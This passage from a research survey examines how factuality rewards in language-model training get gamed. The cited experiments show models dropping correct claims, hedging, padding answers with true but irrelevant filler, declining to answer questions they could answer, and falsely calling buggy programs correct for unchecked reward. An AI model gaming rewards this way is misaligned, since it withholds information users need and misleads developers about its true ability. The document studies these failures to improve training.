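A later version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* adds a theoretical result. The reward makes responses with errors less likely but preserves the distribution of error-free ones. The reason is visible in the standard solution for a reward combined with a drift penalty. If training runs to its optimum, it multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor proportional to

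e^(*r*/β)

where *r* is the response's reward and β the weight of the penalty. Every error-free response has the same reward, so all of them grow by the same factor and keep their relative proportions.

This rules out empty text if the original model never wrote any, but it does allow shorter answers. Suppose the original model writes five claims half the time and 20 claims the other half, and each claim is 95% likely to be right. Among the error-free responses, 68% are short ones. A model trained to the optimum would write 9.7 claims on average instead of 12.5, while still giving every kind of response that the original model got right.

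A checker that makes mistakes weakens the guarantee. Suppose false alarms give a long error-free answer an average reward 0.01 lower than a short one. At the optimum, this gap multiplies the probability of the short answer relative to the long one by about 28 when β = 0.003, and by about 22,000 when β = 0.001. These numbers are only a rough guide, because training stops well before the optimum and GRPO rescales rewards. But they suggest why a threefold change in the penalty could make the difference between useful answers and empty ones.

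The guarantee also assumes that training can adjust the probability of each response separately. This is possible only if something the model has learned distinguishes its true claims from its false ones. Otherwise, the only reliable way for the model to reduce its errors is to make fewer claims.

### Caution or lost detail

A model that stops making claims it would have got wrong is behaving well. An evaluator can tell this apart from the vagueness failure by comparing the accuracy of the claims the model dropped with the accuracy of those it kept.

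Published averages are often enough for a rough estimate of the share of lost claims that were right. Before training, MiMo made 14.2 claims per answer on FACTS Grounding, of which 85.2%, or 12.1, were right. After training, it made 5.4, of which 94.0%, or 5.1, were right. It lost 8.8 claims per answer, and 7.0 of them, about 80%, were right. If it had deleted claims at random, the share would have been 85%, as in its original answers. The table repeats the calculation for other results from Wang and colleagues and, in the last row, for the biographies from Chen, Asai and colleagues.

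| Test and model | Claims per answer | Right before training | Right among lost claims | Right among remaining claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding, MiMo-7B | 14.2 → 5.4 | 85% | 80% | 94% |
| FACTS Grounding, Qwen3-4B | 8.5 → 4.2 | 84% | 74% | 93% |
| LongFact, MiMo-7B | 23.3 → 15.9 | 85% | 71% | 91% |
| LongFact, Qwen3-4B | 22.6 → 14.7 | 90% | 76% | 97% |
| FActScore, MiMo-7B | 19.7 → 11.3 | 19% | 8% | 27% |
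| Biographies, Qwen3-8B | 30.0 → 13.6 | 29% | 1% | 63% |

In every row, the lost claims were less reliable than the remaining ones, so none of these models cut claims at random. But MiMo came fairly close on FACTS Grounding, where it removed about four correct claims for every wrong one. That helps a reader only if a false claim does more than four times as much harm as a true one does good. This may be true for drug doses, but it seems unlikely for a summary of a web page, which the reader could have checked.

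On FActScore, the same model with the same training dropped about 11 wrong claims for every right one. Qwen3-4B did even better there, with its right claims rising from 4.8 to 6.1 per question while its total claims halved. The reward alone therefore doesn't determine whether a drop in claims is a failure. It pushed the models to say less everywhere, which was sensible caution where they had been mostly wrong but deprived readers of a good deal of correct information where they had been mostly right.

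The calculation uses net totals, which probably makes the models look more careful than they were. If training removes two correct claims and adds a new one, the totals show a loss of only one. A finer test would match the claims in the old and new answers to the same question and check any left unmatched.

A more direct test is to ask the model for what it left out. If it answers correctly when it has to, it didn't leave the answer out because it didn't know it. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) reports such a case with a reward that penalizes wrong answers and lets the model decline. It tracked more than 430 prompts in each of three runs. Within ten training steps, the typical probability that the model would answer one of these prompts had fallen below 1%, but when forced to answer, it was still right about 95% of the time. In matched control runs, it almost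 always kept answering.

Once every sampled response was a refusal, training could not get the model to answer again. The responses all earned the same reward, so the update was zero, and the drift penalty had become too small to pull the model back toward answering. A developer who looked only at the number of wrong answers would have concluded that the training had worked very well.

The short-answer results from Chen, Asai and colleagues suggest that the model tended to withdraw the answers it was more likely to get wrong. Their figures imply that about 5% of the PopQA answers it withdrew would have been right, compared with 40% of those it still gave. On GPQA, the shares were about 17% and 61%.

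### What nobody seems to have tested

All of this evidence about detection rewards is indirect. No published experiment appears to have rewarded a model for flagging its own contradictions or unsupported claims and then measured whether its answers contained fewer checkable claims as a result. The closest experiments each lack a necessary part of this design.

Prasad and colleagues rewarded a model for correcting its own false claims, and the number of claims in its first drafts barely changed. But they didn't apply the reward to the drafts themselves, so it gave the model no incentive to write vaguer ones.

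The published results on OpenAI's confessions don't include claim counts. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, a program grades answers by exact match, so a vague answer fails. Feng and colleagues measured admissions of failure but didn't reward them.

The argument that detection rewards cause vagueness therefore relies on an analogy with all-or-nothing rewards. Neither an all-or-nothing reward nor a detection reward without a support bonus gives a correct claim any value of its own, and in experiments, small models responded to all-or-nothing rewards by making fewer claims. The analogy is reasonable but incomplete, because a detection reward gives credit for some wrong claims. If that credit is large enough, the earlier calculation predicts more claims and more errors.

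An experiment could settle this without much difficulty by current standards. Researchers could train copies of one model on the same biography questions, with a low reward for caught errors in one group, a high reward in another and none in a third, and apply the reward to the whole text. They could then count the claims in each group's biographies and ask the models directly about the facts they had stopped including. If the low-reward group made as many claims as the group with no reward, vagueness would be much less of a concern for detection rewards than we would expect from the arithmetic.

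## Making weaker claims: hedges, either-or statements and non-answers

A model can make a claim safer by weakening it instead of dropping it, for example by giving a century instead of a year. The response stays just as long and contains as many checkable claims, so the counts used to find the losses in shorter answers would not detect the change.

### From a day to a century

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right if it says Renner moved to Toronto in 1962, and a 20% chance if it says 1958. Its best guess at the exact day has a 30% chance of being right. It can make any of these claims.

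| Claim | Chance of being right | Information if right | Average score, counting information |
|---|---|---|---|
| She moved on 3 May 1962 | 30% | 1.00 | −0.40 |
| She moved in 1962 | 70% | 0.54 | +0.08 |
| She moved in 1958 or 1962 | 90% | 0.49 | +0.34 |
| She moved in the twentieth century | about 100% | 0.18 | +0.18 |

Each claim follows from the one above it, so it is at least as likely to be true. If a checker gives one point for every supported claim, the exact day gets 0.30 points on average and the century gets 1.00. Factual precision therefore rises as the date gets less specific. The detail level also rises, because it counts supported claims regardless of how informative they are.

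Either-or claims also remove contradictions. If a biography dates the same event to 1958 in one paragraph and 1962 in another, the model can write "in 1958 or 1962" in both, and a checker that looks for conflicts between sentences will find none.

The information column uses a measure from *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026). It scores information on a logarithmic scale from 0 for a span of 1,000 years to 1 for an exact day. A year narrows 1,000 years by a factor of 1,000 and a day narrows them by a factor of 365,000, so a year scores log 1,000 / log 365,000, or 0.54. The paper doesn't score "either A or B" statements, and the 0.49 in the table extends its formula to a span of two years.

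In their scoring rule, a correct answer earns its information, a wrong one loses 1 and no answer earns 0. The either-or claim about Renner scores best under this rule. Answering scores better on average than not answering only if the chance of being right exceeds 1/(1 + *G*), where *G* is the answer's information. This threshold is 50% for a day, 65% for a year and 85% for a century, so the less informative a claim is, the surer the model has to be. But the result depends heavily on the penalty. If a wrong answer loses 3 instead of 1, the century scores best again.

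It is easy to measure how specific a date is because every span of time has a length. For other facts, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, count how many entries in the database Wikidata fit a description. About 20,000 of its 12.4 million people were born in London and about 135,000 in England. On their logarithmic scale, "born in London" carries 0.39 units of information and "born in England" carries 0.28.

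The detection rewards analyzed earlier contain no such term. With a reward of 0.5 for a caught error and a support bonus of 0.2, a right claim is worth 0.15 and a wrong one −0.10, no matter how specific the claim is. Stating the exact day is then worth −0.025 on average, the year 0.075 and the century 0.15. A bonus large enough to stop the model from writing empty sentences still favors the vaguest sentence that a checker will accept. If the reward for a caught error is 1.5, the order reverses, because a wrong claim is worth 0.50. Stating the exact day is then worth about 0.40 on average and the century still 0.15, so the model gains by inventing precise dates that it can later retract.

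### Hedges in image captions

The developers of one system for training image captioners encountered hedging and added a penalty for it. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes how they trained Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model that reads images, with GRPO. They used an avoidance reward, meaning that errors lower the reward and the model earns nothing for flagging its own mistakes.

The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, receives the image, the new caption and a reference caption that Gemini wrote earlier. It lists concrete differences between the captions and checks each one against the image, since the reference may also be wrong. It then labels the errors in each caption. A false detail has a weight of 1.6, a missing or incomplete detail 1.25 and a style error 1. In the simpler of two versions, the reward is 1 minus the ratio of the new caption's total error weight to the largest total possible for that number of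 differences.

For example, a photograph might show a café with a green awning and four chairs. The reference mentions both, but the new caption calls the awning red and leaves out the chairs. With one false detail and one omission, its reward is 1 − 2.85/3.2, or 0.11. Leaving out the color as well would raise the reward to 0.22. Writing "a red or green awning" would raise it to 0.61 if the judge listed the phrase as a difference but accepted it. Writing "a green awning" would earn only 0.22, because the missing chairs would then be the only difference, making the reward 1 − 1.25/1.6.

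The judge's instructions therefore count a hedge as an error when the image clearly shows the answer. If the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a neutral reward instead of the maximum, so a short caption can't earn the maximum just by containing nothing to dispute. The second version of the reward subtracts the reference's errors from the new caption's. This gives the model more reason to add detail, because it can outscore a reference that contains errors.

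A separate penalty applies after the judge has finished. A program counts phrases from a fixed list, which includes "possibly", "appears", "roughly", "hard to tell" and either-or statements about objects, colors and numbers. The caption may use one such phrase for every 90 words without charge. Beyond that allowance, the program multiplies the reward by

exp(−*c* × excess hedges)

With *c* at 0.2 and three excess hedges, this is e^(−0.6), which leaves 55% of the reward. The experiments used a milder *c* of 0.1, which leaves 74%.

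Whether a hedge beyond the free allowance still raises the expected score depends on how many differences the judge lists. With five differences, a false detail lowers an otherwise perfect caption's score by 0.2, and one excess hedge lowers it by about 0.095. If the judge accepts the hedge, the model gains by hedging any claim that is more than 48% likely to be false, which seems a reasonable cutoff. With ten differences, the cutoff is 95%. Within the free allowance, hedging raises the expected score for any claim that is at all doubtful.

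The developers tested the penalty by removing it, but only under the second version of the reward. Without the penalty, the captions contained 1.75 hedging phrases per 100 words, compared with 0.89 with it. In a 250-word caption, that is about four hedges without the penalty and two with it. At that length, the penalty applies only to captions with more than two hedges, so the model trained with it seems to have hedged about as much as it could without being penalized.

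On 160 test images, the penalty reduced false details from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption and increased missing facts from 0.76 to 0.80. Both differences are too small to mean much. On a larger validation set, captions had 0.68 more errors than the reference with the penalty, compared with 0.52 more without it. This may be because captions that hedge less commit to more claims and get some of them wrong, but the increase comes from a single comparison and could also be due to chance.

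The developers didn't tune *c*, vary the allowance or test the penalty under the simpler reward. They also didn't separate the penalty's effect from that of the judge's instructions. More seriously, they measured hedging with the same list of phrases that the penalty used. A model that stopped writing "possibly red" and started writing "brightly colored" would appear to have improved. *ClaimDiff-RL* acknowledges that models may hedge in ways the list misses. The comparison with a reference helps, because the judge can count a vague detail as an omission when the reference states it exactly.

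Telling a judge to penalize hedging isn't enough by itself. The developers also trained models on a single score from 0 to 10, again telling the judge to penalize strategic hedging. The captions still became much shorter, with fewer false details and more missing facts. On a public captioning test, the score for stating the number of objects fell from 44.1 to 31.1 when the judge saw no reference caption. It rose to 49.8 under the difference-based reward that takes the reference's errors into account.

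### A verdict that earns its reward unchecked

A model can also replace a claim that the checker will test with one that it won't. Bottman and Oblomkov studied a bug-finding reward that offers this choice on every program, though the model is judging programs it receives rather than its own statements. The model earns *r* for a working counterexample, an input on which the program fails. It earns *b* for the verdict "correct", which the researchers rewarded without running any tests, to imitate tests that miss bugs.

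The threshold for honesty was a *pr*/*b* of 1, where *p* is the share of the model's counterexamples that work. Below it, GRPO turns even a small shortfall into a steady push. Let *b* be 1, *r* be 1.25 and *p* be 0.735, so that a counterexample earns 0.92 on average. If four of eight responses to a buggy program give a counterexample and four say "correct", the group mean is about 0.96. The false verdicts then have an average advantage of +0.04 and the counterexamples −0.04, and each update makes counterexamples a little rarer. (The researchers subtracted the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Dividing would move the threshold.)

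Practice has the opposite effect, because a model that keeps writing counterexamples gets better at them. To isolate this effect, Bottman and Oblomkov trained some models under a lottery, which gave a reward of *r* at random with probability *p*, whether or not the evidence was valid. The two rewards are worth the same at the start, but the lottery gives the model no reason to improve.

They used three tasks. The main one was a set of logic puzzles in Datalog, a simple rule language. The model had to say whether a goal followed from given facts and rules. Answering "derivable" without a proof earned *b*, and answering "underivable" earned *r* only with a correct list of everything that does follow. The second task was the one with Python programs. The third was grade-school mathematics, where the safe option was to say "I don't know".

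Below the threshold, they compared nine matched pairs of runs. All nine lottery runs collapsed, meaning, for the puzzles, that the model ended up reporting at most 20% of underivable goals as underivable. Of the nine runs with a real checker, five ended at 60% or higher, two ended between 20% and 60%, and two collapsed. At a ratio of 0.95 on the easier puzzles, four runs with a real checker first fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Meanwhile, the valid share of their evidence rose from 77% to about 87%, enough to lift *pr*/*b* above 1.

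Runs slightly above the threshold can also get worse before they improve, so a developer might stop one too early. Half of the programs are correct, and learning to call them correct makes the model more likely to call buggy programs correct too. At a ratio of 1.25, the coding models nearly stopped reporting bugs and were still recovering when training ended. When one of them was trained only on buggy programs, this drop disappeared. It was reporting 92% of bugs by step 10, compared with 26% in the mixed run, but by step 30 it was also calling every correct program buggy.

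Bottman and Oblomkov propose a schedule that gives a large reward for checked evidence at first and reduces it once the model's success rate has risen. For the first 200 steps on the harder puzzles, they rewarded only answers with valid evidence, which raised the success rate from 66% to 77%. They then set *r* at 1.39 times *b*. Three runs with this schedule ended up correctly reporting 78% to 82% of underivable goals and never fell below 67%. Three runs trained at that ratio from the start fell to between 4% and 15% and ended between 20% and 47%.

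The schedule is promising, but it has been tested only on the puzzles. On the harder puzzles, the first phase also relied on checking both verdicts, which is possible in Datalog but not in ordinary code. For code, the initial reward also can't be very large, because at a ratio of 3 the models began calling correct programs buggy.

The models had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and were trained for at most 200 steps, and each coding result comes from one run. We don't know whether the threshold holds for larger models or open-ended writing. A model writing a biography can also choose among many weaker claims, rather than a single safe verdict, and how often it gets a specific date right depends on the person.

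Ten models that had learned to answer "derivable" almost every time still contained the information needed for the right verdict, but it had stopped affecting their answers. Before training, the researchers fitted a linear probe to the model's internal activations to separate derivable puzzles from underivable ones. They then applied it unchanged to the ten trained models. Given one puzzle of each kind, the probe still ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time.

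### Longer answers that stop short of yes or no

Rewards that measure style can produce non-answers even when no checker penalizes the model. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and words. It did not depend on whether the model gave an answer or whether that answer was right, so it was neither a detection reward nor an avoidance reward.

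The model was told to end every response with a line giving its answer as yes or no. It did so on 90.0% of 320 test questions before training and on 10.9% afterward. Accuracy fell from 0.500, which is chance level, to 0.072, because a response without an answer counted as wrong. The average response also grew from 107 words to 193 and cited about ten times as many authorities. Someone who judged the responses by their length and apparent detail would have thought they had improved.

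Much of the collapse may instead be due to a limit of 256 tokens per response, which applied in both training and testing. The reward for length kept rising up to about 308 words, which is more than 256 tokens can hold, and responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training. Since the answer came last, the limit may have cut it off. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet separate this from a learned reluctance to answer, and that testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle it. They also used only one model, one random seed and one set of weights for the three features.

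When the trained model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, up from 55.6%. This is weak evidence that the model kept its legal ability, because the figure rests on about 35 answers. On a smaller test set, only one of five answers was right.

Sahoo and Shenk also prove that never answering is the best policy under a reward like theirs. This result is weaker than it sounds, because two responses with the same citations, jargon and length earn the same reward whether or not they answer. Not answering earns more only when responses that answer tend to be shorter, or when the answer takes up space that could have held additional rewarded words.

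The paper proposes several fixes but doesn't test any of them. One adds points for a correct answer. A correct answer would need to be worth about 2 points for a bare "yes" to compete with a long essay, because the bare answer scores about −1.1 on style and a typical late response about 1.0. Another fix subtracts at least 0.5 when the answer line is missing, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. The other proposals are to have the model answer first, stop rewarding length beyond what fits, and count only citations that exist in a database of cases. The penalty for a missing answer is the easiest of these to add, but a model could avoid it by guessing.

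### When a coarse answer is the honest one

If the model doesn't know the day Renner moved, it should give the year. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, 2024) found that, by default, models usually give a specific answer instead, which is often wrong. It also tested a method that samples several answers and combines them into one as specific as the samples allow. When correct answers at any level of detail received credit, this method raised accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points on average.

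Weakening a doubtful claim can also serve the reader better than deleting it. Goren and colleagues' method breaks a finished text into single claims and asks the model how confident it is in each. The model then writes weaker versions of each doubtful claim, and the method keeps the most specific version in which the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. The researchers plotted the share of unsupported claims against the share of information retained and measured the area under the curve, where smaller is better. Weakening doubtful claims instead of deleting them reduced this area by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on other long factual answers. The model has no incentive to be vaguer than necessary, because the method uses no reward and always keeps the most specific version that passes.

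Ellinger and Groh trained models to choose how specific their answers should be. For each question about when or where a famous person was born or died, they sampled 20 answers from the original model and found the most specific value that at least 16 agreed on. If the answers gave different days but the same year, they trained the model to give the year. If enough answers were usable but fewer than 16 agreed on any value, they trained it to say that it didn't know. They used supervised training on these chosen answers, so there was no reward for the model to exploit.

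They compared these models with a cruder remedy that cuts every date back to one fixed level. They chose that level afterward to get the best possible score on the test, using the score from the Renner table averaged over questions.

| Model and treatment | Accuracy on dates | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B, original | 14% | −0.74 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B, all dates cut to the century | 87% | 0.03 |
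| LFM2.5-1.2B, trained | 56% | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 3B, original | 38% | −0.24 |
| Ministral 3 3B, all dates cut to the year | 75% | 0.15 |
| Ministral 3 3B, trained | 70% | 0.30 |
| Gemma 4 31B, original | 50% | −0.03 |
| Gemma 4 31B, all dates cut to the year | 83% | 0.30 |
| Gemma 4 31B, trained | 63% | 0.16 |

The blanket cut gives higher accuracy than training for every model. It raises LFM's accuracy sixfold, but the reader learns little more than the right century. On the score that counts information, the trained version of Ministral does better than the blanket cut; it was less accurate but gave the day when it could. There is no clear difference between the two treatments for LFM on this score. The blanket cut does better for Gemma, whose training evidently didn't teach it enough about when to be specific.

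A reward based on preferences between answers could favor vague answers, just as one based on accuracy could. Ellinger and Groh also compared answers in pairs. A correct answer beat no answer, no answer beat a wrong one, and the more specific of two correct answers won. Generic replies such as "an author" won more often than they lost against every model's answers, both before and after training.

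Readers can hardly infer evasion from a single vague sentence, because "in the twentieth century" may be the most precise date the model can reliably give. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026), which proposes another method for weakening claims, warns that vagueness alone can make a weak system look trustworthy. It recommends reporting how specific the remaining claims are alongside the share that the evidence supports. This would reveal a general shift from specific dates to centuries, but not whether the shift was justified.

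To judge whether a vague claim is justified, an evaluator needs to know what the model could have said. One way is to ask the original model 20 times for the year of Renner's move. If 16 of the answers are 1962 and the trained model writes "in the twentieth century", the training has made the model leave out a date it could have given. If the answers are scattered across several decades, the century is a fair answer. The samples should come from the model before training, since a model that has learned to be vague may answer with the century every time. Asking the trained model directly for the year is a useful second check, as it is for claims that a model has dropped.

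If a model's coarser answers are justified, they should also be more common on questions where it is less confident. In the models that Ellinger and Groh trained, answers became coarser more often where the original model had been less confident. This held for all four models on three sets of questions unlike most of the training data, though the odds of a coarser answer were 11 times higher in one case and only 1.3 times higher in another. Coarseness that merely protected a model's score should depend less on confidence, because a checker that gives every supported claim the same reward never rewards extra detail, even when the model is sure of it.

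A model's answers can be consistent and confident but still wrong. If a model gives the same wrong year 20 times, training it to state that year precisely would make it more specific but no more accurate. *InFact* (2025) describes training that supplies the missing detail from outside the model. As Ellinger and Groh summarize it, one stage replaces a correct but coarse answer with the most specific correct one. The trained models did become more informative. The risk is that a model learns to sound precise about facts it doesn't have, so comparing its answers with its original ones matters when training makes them more specific as well as when it makes them vaguer.

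## Paying for supported claims, and how the bonus is gamed

If the reward gives no credit for correct claims, a model loses nothing by dropping them or making them vague. The obvious remedy is a support bonus for claims that the checker confirms. By the earlier arithmetic, this bonus has to be larger than the reward for a caught error. Researchers have tried several versions of the bonus, but none of the experiments in this section also rewards the model for flagging errors, and apparently no one has tested the two together.

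### Precision, detail and relevance

The reward that several later studies test or adapt comes from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta. For a response with *T* checkable claims, *F* of them supported, it is

*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the response, otherwise 0)

The first term is the smoothed form of factual precision. The second is the support bonus, with a natural logarithm. The third adds μ if the untrained model, acting as judge, rates the new response better than one of its own. A response in the wrong format scores −1 regardless of content.

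The bonus lowers the confidence a model needs before a further claim is worth making. Without it, a new claim has to be more likely to be right than the response's current score, *F*/(*T* + 1). With it, the same steps as before give a cutoff of

[*F*/(*T* + 1)] ÷ [1 + λ(*T* + 2) log((*F* + 2)/(*F* + 1))]

When nine claims out of ten are supported, the cutoff without a bonus is 9/11, or 0.82. Setting λ to 0.1 lowers it to 0.73, and 0.01 lowers it only to 0.81.

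The bonus still matters in long answers, even though it grows logarithmically. The increase in the bonus from one more supported claim shrinks from about 0.0095 after nine supported claims to 0.0011 after 90. But one claim also has less effect on the precision of a long answer, and the two effects nearly cancel. With 90 claims out of 100 supported, the bonus still lowers the cutoff by 0.09, from 0.89 to 0.80.

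A λ of 0.1 is a modest correction. In the earlier example with twelve possible claims about Renner, the model would still leave out the four claims that are 60% likely to be right. λ would have to be about 0.25 for the model to include them.

### What each term did in training

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own most accurate answers, then ran reinforcement learning with different reward weights. The table gives averages over six sets of factual questions. The win rate is the share of questions on which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer over the original model's.

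| Reward | λ | μ | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision alone | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
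| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

When the model was rewarded only for precision, its precision rose by 24.7 percentage points and its detail level rose from 23.5 to 30.0. The increase in detail is surprising because the paper warns that a model trained with this reward learns to write shorter, less detailed answers.

The 1 in the denominator is part of the explanation. It makes a single safe sentence score badly and, at a given precision, gives answers with more claims a higher score. But the incentive is tiny for answers this long, since going from 30 claims to 40 at a precision of two-thirds raises the score only from 0.645 to 0.650.

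Adding claims that are certain to be right brings a much larger gain. If an answer has 20 supported claims out of 30 and the model adds ten of these, the score rises from 0.645 to 0.73. A model that can't tell which of its specific claims are wrong can therefore still raise its score by adding general ones. The trained model also had room to add claims, because the fine-tuned model made only 17.5 supported claims per answer before reinforcement learning. The win rate of 43.5% fits this account, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that some of the facts were less relevant to the question.

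Adding a small detail bonus raised both precision and detail further, but the win rate fell to 36.9%, the lowest of all. The researchers found that the model had inflated both numbers with general statements that were true but not very relevant. The bonus itself is very unlikely to have caused this. At a λ of 0.01, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims raises the bonus by only about 0.002, while the accompanying change in precision raises the precision term by about 0.04. The researchers don't report how much the ablation results varied across repeated runs, so some of the difference between the two rows may be due to chance.

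The relevance term reversed the drop in win rate. With μ at 0.1 and no detail bonus, precision was 23.1 points above the original model's, detail was 23% higher and the win rate was 54.4%. The researchers present this as their main model, so its gain in detail did not come from the logarithmic bonus.

With a λ of 0.1, the model made 88% more supported claims than the original and its precision was 22 points higher, but its win rate fell below 50% again. Compared with the run at 0.01, each answer had on average 11.4 more supported claims and 4.2 more unsupported ones, so about 73% of the net addition was supported, a slightly higher share than in the rest of the answer. The larger bonus seems to have made the answers less relevant rather than less accurate.

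### True claims about something else

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw an extreme case in an early experiment. When asked who Leon Wildes is, the model answered that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. Precision and detail were both high, but the answer's only information about Wildes was his profession.

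*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports the same pattern in a model trained on the smoothed precision term alone. When the prompt requested a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the answer stated that the model had no information about such a person, then listed general facts about garden designers. It scored 0.93. A request about a humorist called Shaolin led to facts about the Shaolin Temple in China, which scored 0.84. Adding a relevance term worth 0.1 would not have changed much, because an answer about Suarez himself with half its claims right would score about 0.5, or 0.6 if the judge preferred it.

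The paper calls such statements *filler claims*, true claims that do not help answer the question. It compared five published training methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. FLAME and FactAlign learn from answers that a program has ranked or labeled in advance. KnowRL and FAITH use reinforcement learning with rewards designed for short questions, and the fifth method is the Meta reward with λ at zero. For each method that produces long answers, 178 to 223 of the 490 biographies, or about two-fifths, contained filler. Under the Meta reward, biographies with more filler scored higher on average.

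That pattern confirms that the loophole exists but doesn't show that training taught the model to use it. The Meta-style model was at the low end of the range, with filler in 36% of its biographies, and models trained with quite different rewards had at least as much. It was also trained for only 400 steps, about a tenth of the published amount, and its reward hardly rose.

A fairer comparison is the share of each model's supported claims that are filler. The table shows this share, calculated from the paper's averages before and after a language model removed irrelevant claims. "Requests" are 248 fact-seeking instructions from Alpaca-Fact. The score, calculated after filler is removed, is the harmonic mean of precision and the number of supported claims as a share of a target (20 for biographies, 19 for requests).

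| Training method | Filler, biographies | Filler, requests | Score, biographies | Score, requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 20% | 0.325 | 0.500 |
| FLAME | 8% | 20% | 0.324 | 0.492 |
| FactAlign | 11% | 20% | 0.326 | 0.478 |
| KnowRL | 12% | 19% | 0.291 | 0.500 |
| Meta reward | 11% | 25% | 0.342 | 0.489 |
| FAITH | – | – | 0.036 | 0.012 |

On biographies, the model trained with the Meta reward produced no more filler than the untrained model. On requests, it produced somewhat more (25% versus 20%). The filter applies the "irrelevant" label too often, since two human annotators who agreed with each other confirmed only 55% of those labels. These results are weak evidence that even a short training run with the reward pushes a model toward filler.

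The Meta reward ranked first on biographies, and its lead over the untrained model was the only significant gain after filtering, apart from an artifact of FAITH's very short answers. The lead is 0.017, and it loses significance if the target rises from 20 claims to 23. On requests, the Meta reward scored below the untrained model, and on TruthfulQA, a test of short questions, accuracy fell from 42% to 23%. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* concludes that none of the five methods improved substantially on the untrained model. The rerun of the Meta reward had much less training than the original, so it is weak evidence about the published result.

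FAITH is at the bottom because its biographies averaged only three words and 0.4 supported claims, though they had the highest precision of any method before filtering. According to the paper, FAITH's reward favors short answers because the reward model accepts an answer that is only part of the reference answer. But the paper's appendix suggests a more direct cause. Fine-tuning on short answers had already cut biographies from 274 words to three before reinforcement learning began, and they stayed at three afterward.

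### A bonus too small for the risk

A support bonus also has to be large enough to offset the reward's other effects. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang and colleagues kept the Meta reward's detail and relevance terms, each weighted 0.1, but replaced the precision term with their all-or-nothing reward for full support.

The bonus is small next to that term. If each sentence has a 95% chance of being supported, writing 20 sentences instead of five raises the average bonus by about 0.12 but lowers the chance of full support from 77% to 36%. The longer answer would match the shorter one's average reward only if λ were about 0.33.

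The two models that Wang and colleagues trained responded differently. With the two extra terms in the reward, Qwen3-4B kept most of its detail on FACTS Grounding. It wrote 8.9 factual sentences per answer, down from 9.5 before training, and its coverage of what the question asked for fell from 0.60 to 0.55. With the all-or-nothing reward alone, it wrote 4.6 sentences and its coverage was 0.43. On two other tests, its coverage with the extra terms was higher than the untrained model's. The extra terms didn't help the Llama model. On FACTS Grounding, its factual sentences per answer fell from 18.4 to 7.5 and its coverage fell from 0.62 to 0.32, below the 0.42 it reached with the all-or-nothing reward alone. Wang and colleagues suspect that models distilled from reasoning models, like this one, more easily start giving short, refusal-like answers.

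The claim-count ratio that Wang and colleagues had tried earlier failed for another reason, since it also paid for false claims.

### Checklists that reward padding

A designer can avoid rewarding statements about immigration law by listing in advance, in a rubric, what a good answer should contain. The model's reward is the weighted share of rubric items that a grader finds in the answer. A true statement that isn't on the rubric earns nothing, but if it isn't penalized either, the model can include everything that might match an item.

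In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the result with medical and science questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with an accurate grader, then asked three frontier models to compare its medical answers with the untrained model's. The frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

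The rubrics help to explain this. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain and under 9% to things it should avoid or get right. During training, answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link as a correlation, since they did not train models on rubrics with a different balance. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found an even more lopsided trade in clinical consultations, where coverage rose by five points and appropriateness fell by 28, to less than half its starting level.

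So a model rewarded only for coverage can put anything in, whereas one rewarded only for precision can leave things out.

### Requiring each sentence to be needed

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced FORK, a reward that combines rubric coverage with a stricter kind of precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both correct and necessary.

A grading model identifies the necessary sentences by first matching sentences to the rubric items they address. Each item has one credit, split equally among the sentences that match it. If three sentences report that Renner wrote a textbook, each gets a third of a credit. A sentence about how corrosion works gets none because it matches no item, while a sentence that addresses several items gets credit from each. The grader then sets a credit threshold for the answer and counts the sentences that reach it as necessary.

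FORK takes the weighted harmonic mean of precision and coverage. A simple average lets a high score on one make up for a low score on the other. For example, an answer with perfect precision that covers a tenth of the rubric would average 0.55, but its harmonic mean is 0.18. When Ryu and colleagues tried the simple average in training, coverage dropped from 32.5% to 26.2% and precision rose by two points, a mild version of the shift toward safe, short answers.

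The table shows their results on medical questions, again with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. GPT-5.4 did the grading. The win rate is against the untrained model and was judged without a rubric.

| Reward | Rubric coverage | Precision | Win rate | Length, relative to untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
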